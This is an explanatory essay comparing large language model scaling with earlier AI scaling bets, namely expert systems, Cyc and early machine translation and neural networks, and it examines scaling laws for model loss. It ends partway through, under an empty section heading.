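# Whether scaling large language models differs in kind from past failed AI scaling bets

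## Language models, expert systems and Cyc: what was scaled in each

Large language models produce text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece of it. ChatGPT made them familiar to the public in late 2022. Developers have improved them largely by increasing the number of parameters (the values adjusted during training), the amount of training text and the amount of computation. Some researchers expect this scaling to lead to general intelligence, the ability to do, or learn to do, most of the mental work people do, including work nobody prepared the system for.

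People in artificial intelligence (AI) have had such expectations before. In the 1970s and 1980s they built expert systems, programs that solve problems in one field by applying if-then rules drawn from interviews with specialists. In 1984 the computer scientist Douglas Lenat began Cyc, a project to encode common sense as millions of logical statements. Neither led to general intelligence. Sceptics see language models as another case of the same kind, while proponents think the similarity is superficial. To judge who is right, we need to know what the builders of each system were adding more of, and why they thought adding more would work.

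### The parts of a scaling bet

A scaling bet is the belief that giving an existing method more of some resource will be enough to reach general intelligence. Besides that goal, the bet has three parts. The resource is whatever the builders add, such as rules, staff, text or chips. The yardstick is the quantity they measure to find out whether adding it helps. The supposed relation is a claim about how much the yardstick moves for each unit of resource and whether the gains will continue, level off or speed up.

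Each part of the bet can fail separately. Builders may run out of the resource, or adding more of it may bring smaller gains. Performance on the chosen measure may also keep improving without bringing the goal closer. Chess programs, for example, played better for decades as computers got faster, but they didn't become able to do anything else. The bet is also on an existing method, so if builders have to keep inventing new techniques to use what they add, they are no longer making quite the same bet.

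### Expert systems

MYCIN, a program written at Stanford University in the 1970s, advised doctors on infections and the drugs to treat them. It stored each fact about a patient as an object, an attribute and a value (this organism, shape, rod), with a "certainty factor" from −1 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). Van Melle's *The Structure of the MYCIN System* prints a typical rule, number 36, which in plain English reads: if an organism is gram-negative (a result of a standard staining test), rod-shaped and anaerobic (able to grow without oxygen), there is suggestive evidence (0.6) that it is bacteroides.

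Suppose MYCIN is identifying an organism grown from a patient's blood. The program fetches every rule whose conclusion concerns identity, including rule 36, which has three conditions. The doctor has already entered the stain and the shape, both with certainty 1. MYCIN has no value for oxygen, so it makes finding one a new goal and tries the rules that could supply it. If they all fail, it asks the doctor. Say the doctor answers "anaerobic" with certainty 0.8. MYCIN takes the lowest of the three certainties, 0.8, multiplies it by the rule's own 0.6, and records bacteroides with a certainty of 0.48. Rule 36 has now "fired", and other rules then raise or lower that figure or propose other organisms. After about fifty questions, the program prints a diagnosis and a dose.

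All the medical knowledge in this procedure is in the rules. The part that chains them together is short and would work equally well with rules about geology. For MYCIN, a medical expert stated a piece of knowledge in English and a programmer turned it into code, and the rule base grew this way to about 500 rules. Later, according to *How the AI Boom Went Bust* in Communications of the ACM, this became the job of "knowledge engineers", who interviewed specialists, drafted rules, ran them on test cases, traced each mistake to the rules behind it and went back to the specialist for a correction.

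The builders' clearest statement of what they expected from more rules is in *On the Thresholds of Knowledge*, a 1987 paper by Lenat and Edward Feigenbaum, the Stanford professor who did most to promote expert systems. They drew a program's performance on a task as a curve rising with the amount it knows. Up to the competence of an ordinary practitioner, each added piece of knowledge improves performance more than the one before. Past that point the gains shrink, because new rules cover only rare cases, and beyond the level of the best experts they shrink further. They thought many practical tasks needed only 50 to 1,000 rules for competence, and about as many again to cover much of the remaining distance to full expertise.

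The 1987 paper's best numbers came from Dendral, an earlier Stanford program that worked out the structure of molecules. For one chemical formula, the limits of three-dimensional space alone left 42,867,912 candidate structures. Rules about chemical bonds cut this to 14,715,814, rules of thumb for reading a mass spectrum cut it to 1,284,792, and basic chemistry cut it to 1,074,648. Rules for interpreting nuclear magnetic resonance measurements left one. This is evidence that knowledge can replace search, but it covers only one molecule, and the steps are so uneven (the last removed over a million candidates, the one before it about a sixth) that nobody could have used them to predict the effect of the next batch of rules. The paper's curve is a sketch with no units on either axis.

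The curve also covers only a single task, and it levels off. An expert system on its own was therefore hardly a bet on general intelligence. Feigenbaum claimed that a program needed only a few hundred well-chosen rules to match a professional. Lenat and Feigenbaum made the larger bet elsewhere in the same paper, in their "Knowledge is All There Is Hypothesis", which proposed that intelligent behaviour required no undiscovered method of reasoning. They held that researchers already understood deduction, induction and analogy well enough, so the remaining task was to supply programs with the knowledge they lacked.

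### Cyc

Lenat believed this partly because his earlier programs, which searched for new mathematical ideas and rules of thumb, started well but stopped finding new ones once they had exhausted the rules he gave them. Expert systems had a related weakness called brittleness, meaning they failed sharply on cases slightly outside those they were prepared for. Lenat and Feigenbaum imagined a skin disease program that diagnoses measles in a car with reddish spots. A person avoids that mistake by using general knowledge that textbooks leave out, which Cyc was meant to hold.

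An assertion in Cyc is a sentence in formal logic. "People love their children" becomes: for any x and y, if x is a person and x is a parent of y, then x loves y. Lenat and Marcus (2023), in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, show such an assertion at work on a small question. A person sees their daughter take her first step; is that person smiling? Five more assertions are available:

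- A daughter is one of a person's children.
- Somebody who sees an event knows who did what.
- A first step is a significant accomplishment.
- Learning that someone you love has accomplished something significant makes you happy.
- When something makes you happy, you smile.

To show that the person is smiling, the program starts by assuming that the person is not. It then combines statements two at a time. Daughters are children and people love their children, so people love their daughters, and this person therefore loves this girl. The person saw her walk and so knows that she did it. Because it was her first step, it was an accomplishment, which would make the person happy and therefore smile. This contradicts the starting assumption, which the program discards. The chain of steps also serves as an explanation of the answer. Each assertion holds only by default (some parents do not love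 their children), so the result is a strong argument rather than a proof.

Answering one question about one smile takes six assertions. In *CYC*, Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985) planned to write enough assertions to cover everyday life. Their staff would work through a one-volume desk encyclopedia of about 30,000 articles, encoding both what each article stated and the knowledge it assumed. They estimated that, at one paragraph per person per day, this would take about 150 person-years, spread over roughly a decade.

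Cyc's builders expected the work to get easier as the knowledge base grew. They reasoned that a new piece of knowledge usually resembles an old one, so a bigger store makes it likelier that a worker can copy an existing entry and edit it. Eventually the program would find the analogy and do much of the editing itself. They chose to check this by counting the new common-sense entries each article required, which is a sensible test and a better one than Cyc usually gets credit for. In late 1985 an average article required dozens, and they guessed that the number would settle at about 0.1 per article after a few thousand articles. If it didn't fall, they wrote, common sense might keep "exploding" in size and the design would need rethinking.

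In *CYC*, Lenat (1995) reported that the project had taken a "person-century" of effort and produced about 100,000 concepts and about a million hand-made axioms. He added that the exact numbers are unimportant, since one general rule can replace a million particular ones. That is a fair point about logic, but it leaves outsiders with no number that shows whether the project is getting closer to its goal.

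The 1995 article also contains the forecast on which the project depended. Lenat argued that programs could not learn by reading, because understanding a text requires the knowledge one hopes to get from it. His solution was to "prime the pump" by entering a million axioms by hand. He expected this critical mass to let language understanding and machine learning take over collecting knowledge from the mid-1990s. Later accounts call this the "knowledge pump". By his count, the million axioms were in place when he wrote the article. He said the project was moving toward this transition to automated collection and that he had very high hopes for the next ten years.

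Cyc never made the transition to learning by itself. In March 2016, 31 years into the project, MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years’ Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* reported that Cyc's makers considered it ready for use. Seven years later, Lenat and Marcus still described tens of millions of assertions written by hand, each checked by a person before it was added. They put the work at 2,000 person-years. Software helped the staff generalise entries and notice contradictions, so the existing knowledge did make it a little easier to add more. Liu's *Cyc*, a history published in April 2025, puts the final size at about 30 million assertions and the cost at about $200 million. Liu finds no evidence of general intelligence and no sign that the system had begun to learn by itself.

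These totals allow a rough test of whether a growing store of knowledge made new knowledge much easier to add. Up to 1995 Cyc's staff produced about 10,000 assertions per person-year. Over the following decades they added some 29 million in about 1,900 person-years, or roughly 15,000 per person-year. If the relation held, the second rate should be many times the first, but it is only about 50% higher. The average hides a late improvement. Liu's figures put the cost of an assertion at about $5 until 2010 and about $0.70 after 2015, but by then the company was mostly serving commercial clients, and business rules already written down are easier to formalise than common sense. A sevenfold saving over thirty years also looks more like the result of ordinary practice than of existing knowledge speeding up the addition of more.

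(The cost is in some dispute. Communications of the ACM gives Cyc 400 researchers and more than $500 million from its first sponsor, an industry consortium called MCC. A staff of 400 would have used up 2,000 person-years in five years, and Lenat and Marcus speak of a 50-person project lasting four decades, so the larger figures perhaps describe the whole consortium.)

As Cyc's store of knowledge grew, its general-purpose reasoner became hopelessly slow. Lenat's team therefore wrote specialised reasoners, each fast on one type of problem, such as following chains of "is located in" relations or balancing chemical equations. They had 20 by 1989 and over 1,100 by 2023. Around 2013, after the general reasoner had failed to finish on more than a million queries in a row, the team quietly switched it off. Cyc was thus only a loose test of adding knowledge to a fixed method, because its reasoning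 methods changed too. In *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, Wolfram (2023), an admirer who never managed to use Cyc himself, called it a magnificent experiment that, if nothing else, showed the need for frameworks beyond logic alone.

### How a language model is made

The makers of a language model write a general program with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights, and a procedure for adjusting them. They do not write assertions or rules into the model. The weights start out random, and what the finished model can do depends on the values that training gives them.

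A language model works on text that a separate program has split into tokens. A token is a common word, a fragment of a rarer one, or a punctuation mark, and a model typically has a fixed vocabulary of tens or hundreds of thousands of them. In 1995 Lenat used the sentence "The police arrested the demonstrators because they feared violence" to show why computers need common sense. Given every token up to and including "feared", a language model has to predict the next one. It converts each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through many layers of arithmetic. In each layer, the calculation for one position can use the numbers for earlier positions, so the result at "feared" can depend on "police" and "demonstrators". The model then outputs a probability for every token in the vocabulary, perhaps 0.25 for "violence".

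The true next token is "violence", so the training procedure can score the guess. The score is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token. A probability of 1 costs nothing, 0.25 costs 1.39, and 0.01 costs 4.61. The average over a long text is the loss, or log-perplexity:

loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(correct token, given the tokens before it)

where N is the number of tokens and the sum runs over all of them. If a model gives the correct tokens in a four-token text the probabilities 0.5, 0.1, 0.9 and 0.25, its loss is 1.12. Raising e to that power gives the perplexity, about 3.1, which means that on average the model is as uncertain as someone choosing evenly among three tokens. An untrained model that spreads its guesses evenly over 50,000 tokens has a loss of 10.8. No model can get to zero, because people do not write predictably enough.

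Training lowers this number. For each batch of text, the training procedure uses calculus to work out which way to adjust each weight to make the correct tokens slightly more probable. It adjusts all the weights at once and moves on to the next batch, covering trillions of tokens for a large model. This first stage is called pretraining. Researchers measure the loss on text they held back from training, since a model could do well on familiar text by memorising it. In this report, "loss" means the loss on held-back text, and lower is better.

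Lenat wrote in 1995 that statistics about which words occur together could not settle who "they" are in his example sentence. Pretraining uses only evidence about which tokens follow which, but it fits a vastly richer function than the word counts he had in mind. Nobody tells the model that police officers fear violence, but training can store such information in the weights if it helps the model predict text. The information is then in a form that no person wrote and that people cannot simply read.

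A pretrained model continues documents. To make it answer questions, developers usually train it further on examples of good answers, then use reinforcement learning to reward successful answers or actions. The model makes several attempts at a task, and each is scored using a set of tests for a computer program, a known solution to a mathematics problem, or another model trained on people's ratings. The procedure then adjusts the weights to make the tokens of the better attempts more probable. Because the aim is now to get a result rather than to match what people wrote, developers look at success rates on tasks, which are a more natural measure than loss on held-back text.

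Language models can also use more computation after training. Each token takes roughly the same amount of arithmetic to write, so a model that writes out its working before its final answer does more calculation than one that answers at once. A model can also make many attempts and keep the best. In both cases, the extra computation goes into a single answer and the weights stay the same.

### The bets side by side

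The table's entry for language models describes the original bet, which was on pretraining. More reinforcement learning and more computation per answer were added to the resource later. The supposed relation between resources and general intelligence has two links. The link from resources to loss is based on measured formulas called scaling laws, while the link from loss to general intelligence is a further claim. Cyc's builders had a way to measure progress at the start, but the figures they later published mostly count assertions, which are the resource itself. The goal in the expert systems column is narrower, so expert systems fit the definition of a scaling bet above only when combined with the idea that Lenat took into Cyc.

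| | Expert systems | Cyc | Language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resource | If-then rules taken from specialists, usually some hundreds per system | Hand-written assertions of common sense, eventually about 30 million | Weights, training text and computation |
| Yardstick | Agreement with specialists on test cases | At first, new common-sense entries needed per encyclopedia article; later, mostly the number of assertions | Loss on text held back from training |
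| Supposed relation | Performance climbs steeply up to competence, then levels off | Each addition makes the next one cheaper, until the system can learn by reading | Loss falls predictably as the resources grow, and lower loss brings wider ability |
| Goal | Expert performance in one field | General intelligence, by way of common sense | General intelligence |

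## The argument from past failures, premise by premise

Sceptics seldom write out their historical argument against language models in full. Set in order, it has four premises:

1. Earlier AI methods gave striking results at first.
2. Their makers inferred that more of the same would be enough for general intelligence.
3. The methods then stalled, for reasons that the first results had not shown.
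4. Language models share those reasons.

The conclusion is that language models will probably stall too. Premises 1 to 3 concern the past, so historians can check them. Premise 4 concerns present systems and gives the argument most of its force. Without it, a sceptic has only a base rate, the share of past cases that failed, and that share depends on which cases one counts.

### Early results and what people inferred from them

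Machine translation fits premise 1 best. In 1952 the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel was probably the only person in the world spending more than half his working time on it. In *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages*, Bar-Hillel (1960) estimated that the equivalent of 200 to 250 people were working on it full-time by the end of 1958. In *The Future of Machine Translation*, Bar-Hillel (1962) recalled that the first simulated programs did little more than look up each Russian word in a dictionary, yet an expert reader willing to work at the output could usually make good sense of it. These early results encouraged many researchers, who came to feel that a working system was close.

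Bar-Hillel thought machine translation researchers were deceived because the many problems they had solved were the easy ones. In *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation*, Bar-Hillel (1960) used the example of a twenty-word Russian sentence, which may start with tens of thousands of possible English versions because many words are ambiguous. Suppose a program settles sixteen of the words and leaves four with three candidates each. Only 3⁴ = 81 versions remain, so the program has eliminated more than 99 per cent of the possibilities and looks nearly finished. But the remaining four words are the ones that grammar and neighbouring words could not settle. Bar-Hillel expected the last fifth of the work to take many times the effort of the rest, and thought a few per cent would never be solved.

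Cyc fits premise 1 less well, because the striking early results came from a different method, used in the discovery programs that Lenat wrote before it. One of them, AM, applied a few hundred rules of thumb to about 100 simple mathematical concepts and, by Lenat and Feigenbaum's account, produced hundreds of surprises. Its successor, Eurisko, ran for several thousand hours of computer time in half a dozen fields. Lenat had expected it to run short of computer time, but it ran short of knowledge instead. Cyc, the scaling bet, began as a response to that failure.

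Premise 2 is true of some people and an exaggeration for others. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) collects the best-known forecasts. In 1960 Herbert Simon, a founder of AI, expected that within twenty years machines would do any work a man can do. A few years later Marvin Minsky, another founder, expected researchers to substantially solve the problem of artificial intelligence within a generation. Both forecasts were about the whole field, and neither man said that enlarging one existing method would be enough. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, came closer to a scaling bet. He observed that the brain has trillions of connections while the largest networks had only billions, and was sure "the hardware people" would close the gap.

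Lenat sometimes gave his project a low chance of success. The profile *Doug Lenat* opens with him asking how many people ever get a "2-10% chance" of greatly changing how the world works, and saying that anyone who does should take it. A person can work on a bet for decades while thinking it will probably fail.

The mistake in premise 2 is usually called the first-step fallacy. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a critic of AI since the 1960s, took the term from Bar-Hillel. In the passage Mitchell quotes, Dreyfus defines it as the claim that researchers have been inching along a continuum with AI at its end, so any improvement, however trivial, counts as progress. His brother Stuart, an engineer, compared this to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the Moon.

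The monkey climbing a tree to reach the Moon is a better example than it first appears, because the monkey does get closer as it climbs, and its progress can be measured by height above the ground. It fails because it can climb only as high as the tree, and it can't tell from the lower branches where the tree ends. People can therefore commit the fallacy even when their measurements improve smoothly.

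But avoiding the fallacy only removes a reason to expect success, without giving a reason to expect failure. The charge of first-step thinking also applies equally well to every system short of the goal. Mitchell's examples of supposed first steps are Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997; Watson, the IBM system that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011; and GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020. Deep Blue and Watson led to little that was more general, while GPT-3 led to ChatGPT and a long series of more capable models. In 2021 the charge applied to all three, so no one could have used it to identify which one was worth following.

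### Why the earlier methods stalled

Bar-Hillel also gave a precise account of what would stop machine translation. In his example, little John is looking for his toy box and finally finds it, and the next sentence is "The box was in the pen." A reader knows that "pen" means a playpen because a toy box doesn't fit inside a writing pen. No dictionary or grammar contains this knowledge about the sizes of things, and looking at more of the surrounding text doesn't help a program that lacks it.

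Colleagues replied that one could simply give the machine the knowledge. Bar-Hillel called this "utterly chimerical" because the machine would need a universal encyclopedia and more. Anyone who knows that a room holds exactly eight chairs also knows that it holds more than five, fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on without end. People infer such facts when they need them, and he knew of no serious proposal for making a machine do the same. He concluded that no "existing or imaginable program" could work out the right meaning of "pen" in the story. Two years later he called using learning machines for translation premature at best.

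He identified a real obstacle but was wrong that no one could overcome it. In *Between the Booms* (Communications of the ACM), the historian Thomas Haigh describes part of what happened next. In the 1970s a group at IBM gave up writing rules of language for speech recognition and instead used a large body of text to estimate how likely one word is to follow another. Their best source was 100 million words of legal documents that IBM had digitized while defending itself in an antitrust case. By 1984 the system could reliably transcribe speech with a 5,000-word vocabulary, although a mainframe had to work overnight on each sentence. IBM then extended the approach to translation. Today's language models, which also learn from text, routinely distinguish playpens from writing pens.

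This doesn't refute premise 3, since the method Bar-Hillel criticised did stall where he said it would. But a correct explanation of why a method fails is evidence only about that method and others with the same fault. Bar-Hillel's wider claim, which ruled out every program anyone could imagine, was wrong.

Mitchell blames the failure of expert systems on something similar to the problem with the pen. The specialists who supplied the rules also relied on common sense without noticing, so they never put it into words. Senator (2026), in *Implications for AI Research*, gives a longer list of reasons people turned against these systems: they were brittle, lacked common sense, couldn't learn, had trouble with incomplete or uncertain information, and were expensive to build and maintain.

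Neural networks, often listed among AI's disappointments, complicate the argument for both sides. In 1958 the *New York Times* reported that the US Navy expected the perceptron, an early neural network, to lead to a machine that could walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious. Minsky and Seymour Papert showed in 1969 how little a perceptron could do. A second generation, in the 1980s and 1990s, worked on relatively simple examples but, as Mitchell says, could not scale up to complex problems. Around 2010 neural networks did begin to scale, thanks to huge collections of data from the web, fast parallel chips and better training methods. Language models are neural networks, so a sceptic who counts the earlier stalls as failures should also count the recovery that followed, which happened in part because researchers got much more of the data and computing power they had lacked.

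### Hype, psychology and technical defects

People who say that language models resemble earlier AI may mean that the excitement is the same, that the researchers think the same way, or that the systems have the same fault. Only a shared fault bears directly on whether the method will stall.

Senator mainly compares the booms. He counted titles at AAAI, a leading AI conference. Eight papers at its first meeting, in 1980, had "expert" or "expert system" in the title. Titles mentioning large language models went from one in 2022 to two in 2023, 72 in 2024 and 264 in 2025. The conference has also grown a great deal, so the raw counts exaggerate the contrast. Investment in expert systems was around $1 billion in 1985, while corporate investment in AI was more than $252 billion in 2024. Both booms also relied on special hardware. In the 1980s, small firms built workstations for Lisp, the programming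 language most AI researchers used, and sold them mainly to research laboratories until cheaper general-purpose machines overtook them, whereas the chips for language models come from some of the world's richest companies.

Senator sets aside the question of whether language models will reach general intelligence and describes three ways for a boom to end. In disillusionment, inflated hopes fail and funding disappears, as happened with expert systems. In realism, enthusiasm shrinks gradually and the technology becomes one component among others. In what he calls explosion, the expectations come true, as they eventually did for the internet. He thinks realism is the most likely outcome, but he doesn't rule out that scaling current techniques will lead to general intelligence.

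Haigh's *Artificial Intelligence Then and Now*, in Communications of the ACM, compares twentieth-century AI with present-day AI in a table of twelve rows. Four rows show that both eras were full of hype, needed the fastest computers, used "AI" for an arbitrary collection of technologies and had only a loose connection to human thinking. Four others describe how the systems work, and all four show a change: from symbols to networks, from heuristic search to statistical prediction, from rules formulated by people to training on masses of data, and from explicit statements to knowledge spread over weights. Haigh doubts that a technology so good at faking intelligence is the best platform for building the real thing. But his table gives little support to a technical analogy between the eras, because most of the similarities it lists are not in how the systems work.

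To see how little hype can tell us, consider the odds that a method will stall, before and after we learn that it caused a great deal of excitement:

odds of stalling, given hype = prior odds × P(hype if it stalls) / P(hype if it succeeds)

If successful technologies generate as much hype as unsuccessful ones, the fraction is 1 and the odds do not change. History suggests it is close to 1. Haigh notes that European investors paid for far too many American railways in the nineteenth century, and railways still transformed the country. Cisco, which makes networking equipment, was briefly the most valuable company in the world in March 2000. It has since dropped out of the top fifty, though its sales and profits are higher and the internet is everywhere. Hype can matter indirectly, since a financial crash would leave less money for chips, but a shortage of chips would not show what the method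 could have done with more.

Mitchell's main subject is the psychological comparison. She describes four fallacies that make people, including experts, too optimistic about AI. One is first-step thinking. Another is assuming that whatever is hard for people is hard for machines, even though chess turned out to be easier to automate than walking down a crowded pavement. She also warns against what the computer scientist Drew McDermott called wishful mnemonics, such as naming part of a program "UNDERSTAND" and then believing that it understands. McDermott advised calling it "G0034" to see whether anyone was still convinced. Mitchell finds the same habit in tests with names like "reading comprehension", on which a program can score well by exploiting statistical shortcuts.

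If Mitchell is right, we should give less weight to researchers' confident forecasts. But ignoring a forecast of success only returns us to what we believed before we heard it, which isn't a reason to expect failure. Sceptics misjudge difficulty too. About a year and a half before ChatGPT came out, Mitchell's abstract listed conversational companions among the technologies that had proved much harder than many people expected.

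Her remaining fallacy, that intelligence is all in the brain, is a claim about the machines. She cites evidence that people build abstract concepts on bodily experience and that emotion is part of how they reason. If intelligence requires these things, a system without a body would lack something essential, and so would nearly every AI system built so far. Premise 4 needs this kind of claim, but her evidence comes from humans and doesn't show that every kind of intelligence must work the way theirs does.

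### A test for a difference in kind

Proponents reply to premise 4 that language models differ in kind from what came before. This reply is meaningful only if "in kind" excludes differences that are merely large or striking. A difference in kind must remove the cause of an earlier failure, rather than just delay the failure or make it bigger. A feature of language models therefore doesn't qualify if the old system, given that feature and nothing else, would still have failed from the same cause, perhaps later or at greater expense.

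The perceptron allows an unusually clean trial, because the cause of its failure is a piece of algebra. A perceptron multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and answers yes if the total is greater than a threshold t. Give it two inputs, each either 0 or 1, and ask it to answer yes when exactly one of them is 1. The weights must then satisfy

w₁ > t,  w₂ > t,  t ≥ 0,  w₁ + w₂ ≤ t

The first two conditions make w₁ + w₂ greater than 2t. Because t is at least 0, the sum is also greater than t, which contradicts the last condition. No weights meet all the conditions, so more training or a faster machine would not help. An extra layer of units solves the problem, which makes it a difference in kind with respect to this failure. One unit turns on when at least one input is 1, another turns on when both are, and a final unit turns on when the first is on and the second is off.

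It didn't make neural networks useful by itself. As *Between the Booms* explains, once a network had several layers, researchers needed a method for adjusting weights that affected the output through many paths. A 1986 article by David Rumelhart, Hinton and Ronald Williams presented the method that became standard. That method needed a great deal of data and computing power.

A difference in chip speed usually fails the test. MYCIN would have reached the same diagnosis sooner on a chip a million times faster, but its rules would have had the same gaps. Programs that search through possibilities also gain little from speed. If there are 10 options at each step, looking n steps ahead means examining 10ⁿ sequences, so a machine a million times faster can look only six steps further in the same time. Lenat and Feigenbaum argued in 1987 that faster or more parallel machines save a constant factor,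 while knowledge may "chip at the exponent". For example, if knowledge rules out all but two of the ten options at each step, a 20-step search shrinks from 10²⁰ sequences to 2²⁰, or about a million.

They allowed an exception for tasks with a fixed target. A chess program needs only a certain depth of search to beat every human player, and a large enough constant-factor increase in computing power will let it search that deep. Where a shortage of computing power was part of the cause of a failure, as it was for the neural networks of the 1990s, faster chips do remove that part. So whether a feature passes depends on the failure in question.

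Learning from data is a more serious candidate. If Cyc's builders had been able to extract knowledge from text without writing and checking each assertion by hand, that labor would no longer have held them back, so learning passes on this point. Lenat and Feigenbaum had rejected learning as a way to begin because a program that knows little cannot learn much quickly, which they called a "Catch 22". Pretraining gets past this obstacle even though it starts from random weights. Their claim still holds only with respect to speed, since a large model needs trillions of tokens.

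A system that learns everything it knows can still be brittle, failing on cases only slightly different from those it was trained on. Mitchell describes shortcut learning, in which a network picks up a statistical association that gives the right answers on its training data for the wrong reasons, then fails when the association no longer holds. Learning also requires data, and if the supply of text runs short, the old shortage of knowledge may return in another form.

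### Do language models have the old defects?

Dreyfus and Dreyfus divide early AI into a school that used logic and treated both minds and computers as systems for manipulating symbols, and a school that used statistics and modelled its systems on the brain. Many of the failures that sceptics cite, including expert systems and Cyc, come from the logic school, whereas language models belong to the statistical one. A defect peculiar to hand-written symbols therefore cannot support premise 4, and the sceptic needs a fault that both schools share.

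The psychologist Gary Marcus has long argued that there is one. His most detailed argument comparing language models with Cyc is in a 2023 paper he wrote with Lenat. They call language models untrustworthy, unstable and brittle, and blame poor handling of knowledge, reasoning and world models, a diagnosis Marcus had already published in 2020. They list sixteen abilities that a trustworthy general AI needs and say language models struggle with most of them.

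Cyc had several of these abilities. It showed its reasoning, with the source of every fact, and kept contexts apart, so it could name Jedi in the world of *Star Wars* and say there are none in the real one. It could also weigh conflicting arguments. The paper gives the example of Fred, a Spaniard who lives in Vitoria. Most Spaniards speak Spanish at home, but in the example most residents of Vitoria speak Basque, and Cyc gives more weight to the argument about Vitoria because it is more specific. ChatGPT, by contrast, told Lenat and Marcus in 2023 that Romeo kills himself at the end of *Romeo and Juliet*, and then that there was no way to know whether he dies during the play.

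They also suggest a cause, which is that people rarely write down what everyone knows. A web search for whether people believe that cats can breathe finds millions of pages on related questions and none on that one. If so, models trained on text would lack common-sense knowledge, a technical defect that scaling up with more text of the same kind wouldn't fix. But unstated facts still affect what people write. Stories in which cats drown, choke or pant make sense only if cats breathe, and a model can predict such stories better if it represents that fact. Lenat and Marcus reported that ChatGPT wrongly answered a question about whether Vladimir Putin believes cats can breathe. The leading models no longer have trouble with questions of that sort.

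Their paper is also hard to use in support of premise 4, because Cyc had the abilities they find missing from language models and stalled anyway. The lack of those abilities therefore cannot be what stopped Cyc. Lenat and Marcus acknowledge that Cyc's knowledge was often not broad or deep enough, that Cyc was often too slow, and that it understood and wrote English less well than the chatbots. Language models do well in these areas. Lenat and Marcus also place the two systems at opposite poles and propose combining them, which makes sense only if the systems have different faults. Their paper gives good reason to think that language models have defects, but less reason to think that these are the same defects Cyc had.

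Two years later, *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025) argues that their charges of untrustworthiness, instability and brittleness have continued to prove true, while developers spend ever more data, training time and chips on marginal improvements. The complaint about reliability has held up better than the one about marginal improvement.

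Expert systems make a stronger comparison because they failed partly for lack of common sense, and Lenat and Marcus find the same weakness in language models. The table shows the test for a difference in kind applied to each of Senator's five limits.

| Limit of expert systems, from Senator | What changes with language models | Is the cause gone? |
|---|---|---|
| Lack of common sense | Training on general text supplies a great deal that no specialist would think to state | Largely, for everyday questions |
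| Inability to learn | Training adjusts the weights, which then stay fixed until developers train the model again | During training only |
| Trouble with incomplete or uncertain information | The model always has a probability for each possible next token, so a gap in the input does not stop it | Yes, though it may fill the gap with something false |
| Brittleness | Far wider coverage leaves fewer cases outside it | Researchers disagree |
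| Expense of building and maintaining | One model serves many fields, but training it costs a great deal | Only the separate cost for each field |

On this reading, premise 4 is partly true. A sceptic can no longer support it by claiming that language models lack common sense in general, and has to argue that brittleness, or the inability to keep learning after training, is enough to keep them from general intelligence.

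### Earlier claims to be different

Like proponents of language models today, Lenat and Feigenbaum argued that their case was new, and their 1987 paper is largely devoted to that argument. In the prevailing view of early AI, they wrote, a program's power came from its reasoning procedure, but Dendral had shown that it came from the program's knowledge. They dismissed researchers who were still looking for a simpler route, including those who thought "If only our neural net were big enough."

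The explosion of possibilities had in fact defeated programs that relied on search, and knowledge does shrink the exponent, so by the test above the knowledge-based approach differed in kind from blind search. Its builders could also plan. Lenat and Feigenbaum estimated that a knowledge base of under a million frames (structured entries, each describing one concept) would take about two person-centuries, $50 million and a decade. Lenat reported a million axioms in 1995. Although axioms and frames are different units, this suggests that the team did not fall badly behind the plan, yet Cyc did not begin to learn by itself.

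Before earlier failures, people also claimed that their approach was different, so the claim is weak evidence without an argument to support it. Even a sound argument that one cause of failure is gone doesn't rule out others. Giving programs knowledge dealt with the explosion of search, but Cyc's builders still had to obtain enough knowledge and make the system reason with it fast enough. Learning from text removes much of the labour of obtaining knowledge, but language models could still face an obstacle that neither Dendral nor Cyc got far enough to meet.

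## Scaling laws: what is measured and how well it predicts

Proponents of language models usually begin their reply to the historical argument with measurements of how loss changes with resources. Researchers have studied this relationship more closely than any other part of the scaling bet, and have fitted scaling laws that give loss as a function of model size, amount of data and computation. If such a law is accurate, a developer can estimate how well a model will predict text before paying to train it.

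### How researchers arrived at the formula

In an early broad study, *Deep Learning Scaling Is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), Joel Hestness and colleagues at Baidu trained neural networks for translation, language modelling, speech recognition and image recognition on increasingly large datasets. In all four fields the error followed a power law, meaning each doubling of the data cut the error by about the same percentage. A power law is a straight line on a graph with logarithmic axes. Better network designs lowered the line but mostly didn't change its slope.

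Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI extended this to language models in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). They found separate power laws for the number of parameters, the amount of data and the amount of computation. The one for parameters is

L = (N_c / N)^α

where L is the loss, N is the number of parameters, N_c is a constant and the exponent α is about 0.075. Doubling the parameters therefore multiplies the loss by 2^−0.075, or 0.95. The exponent was about 0.095 for data and 0.05 for computation, so ten times the computation cuts the loss by about 11%.

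The 2020 paper also recommended that developers with ten times the computation make their model 5.5 times larger but train it on only 1.8 times as much text. Developers largely followed this advice. OpenAI trained GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens, and DeepMind trained Gopher, with 280 billion parameters, also on 300 billion tokens.

The advice was wrong. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained over 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They concluded that developers should double the training data whenever they double the parameters.

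Hoffmann and colleagues traced much of their disagreement with Kaplan's team to the training schedule. Training makes large adjustments to a model's weights at first and smaller ones near the end, and a run needs the smaller ones to reach its best loss. Kaplan's team used the same schedule for every model. To estimate how a model would do with less text, they measured its loss partway through a long run, while the adjustments were still large. This made short training look worse than it was and, according to Hoffmann and colleagues, helped shift the advice towards bigger models. Most of the 2020 models were also very small, many with under 100 million parameters. The best loss for a given amount of computation doesn't follow a perfectly straight line as models grow.

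The new rule of thumb was about 20 tokens per parameter. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) puts GPT-3 and Gopher at only one or two. The rule gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget, but many developers now train on far more than 20 tokens per parameter because a small, heavily trained model is cheaper to run.

### What the formula gives

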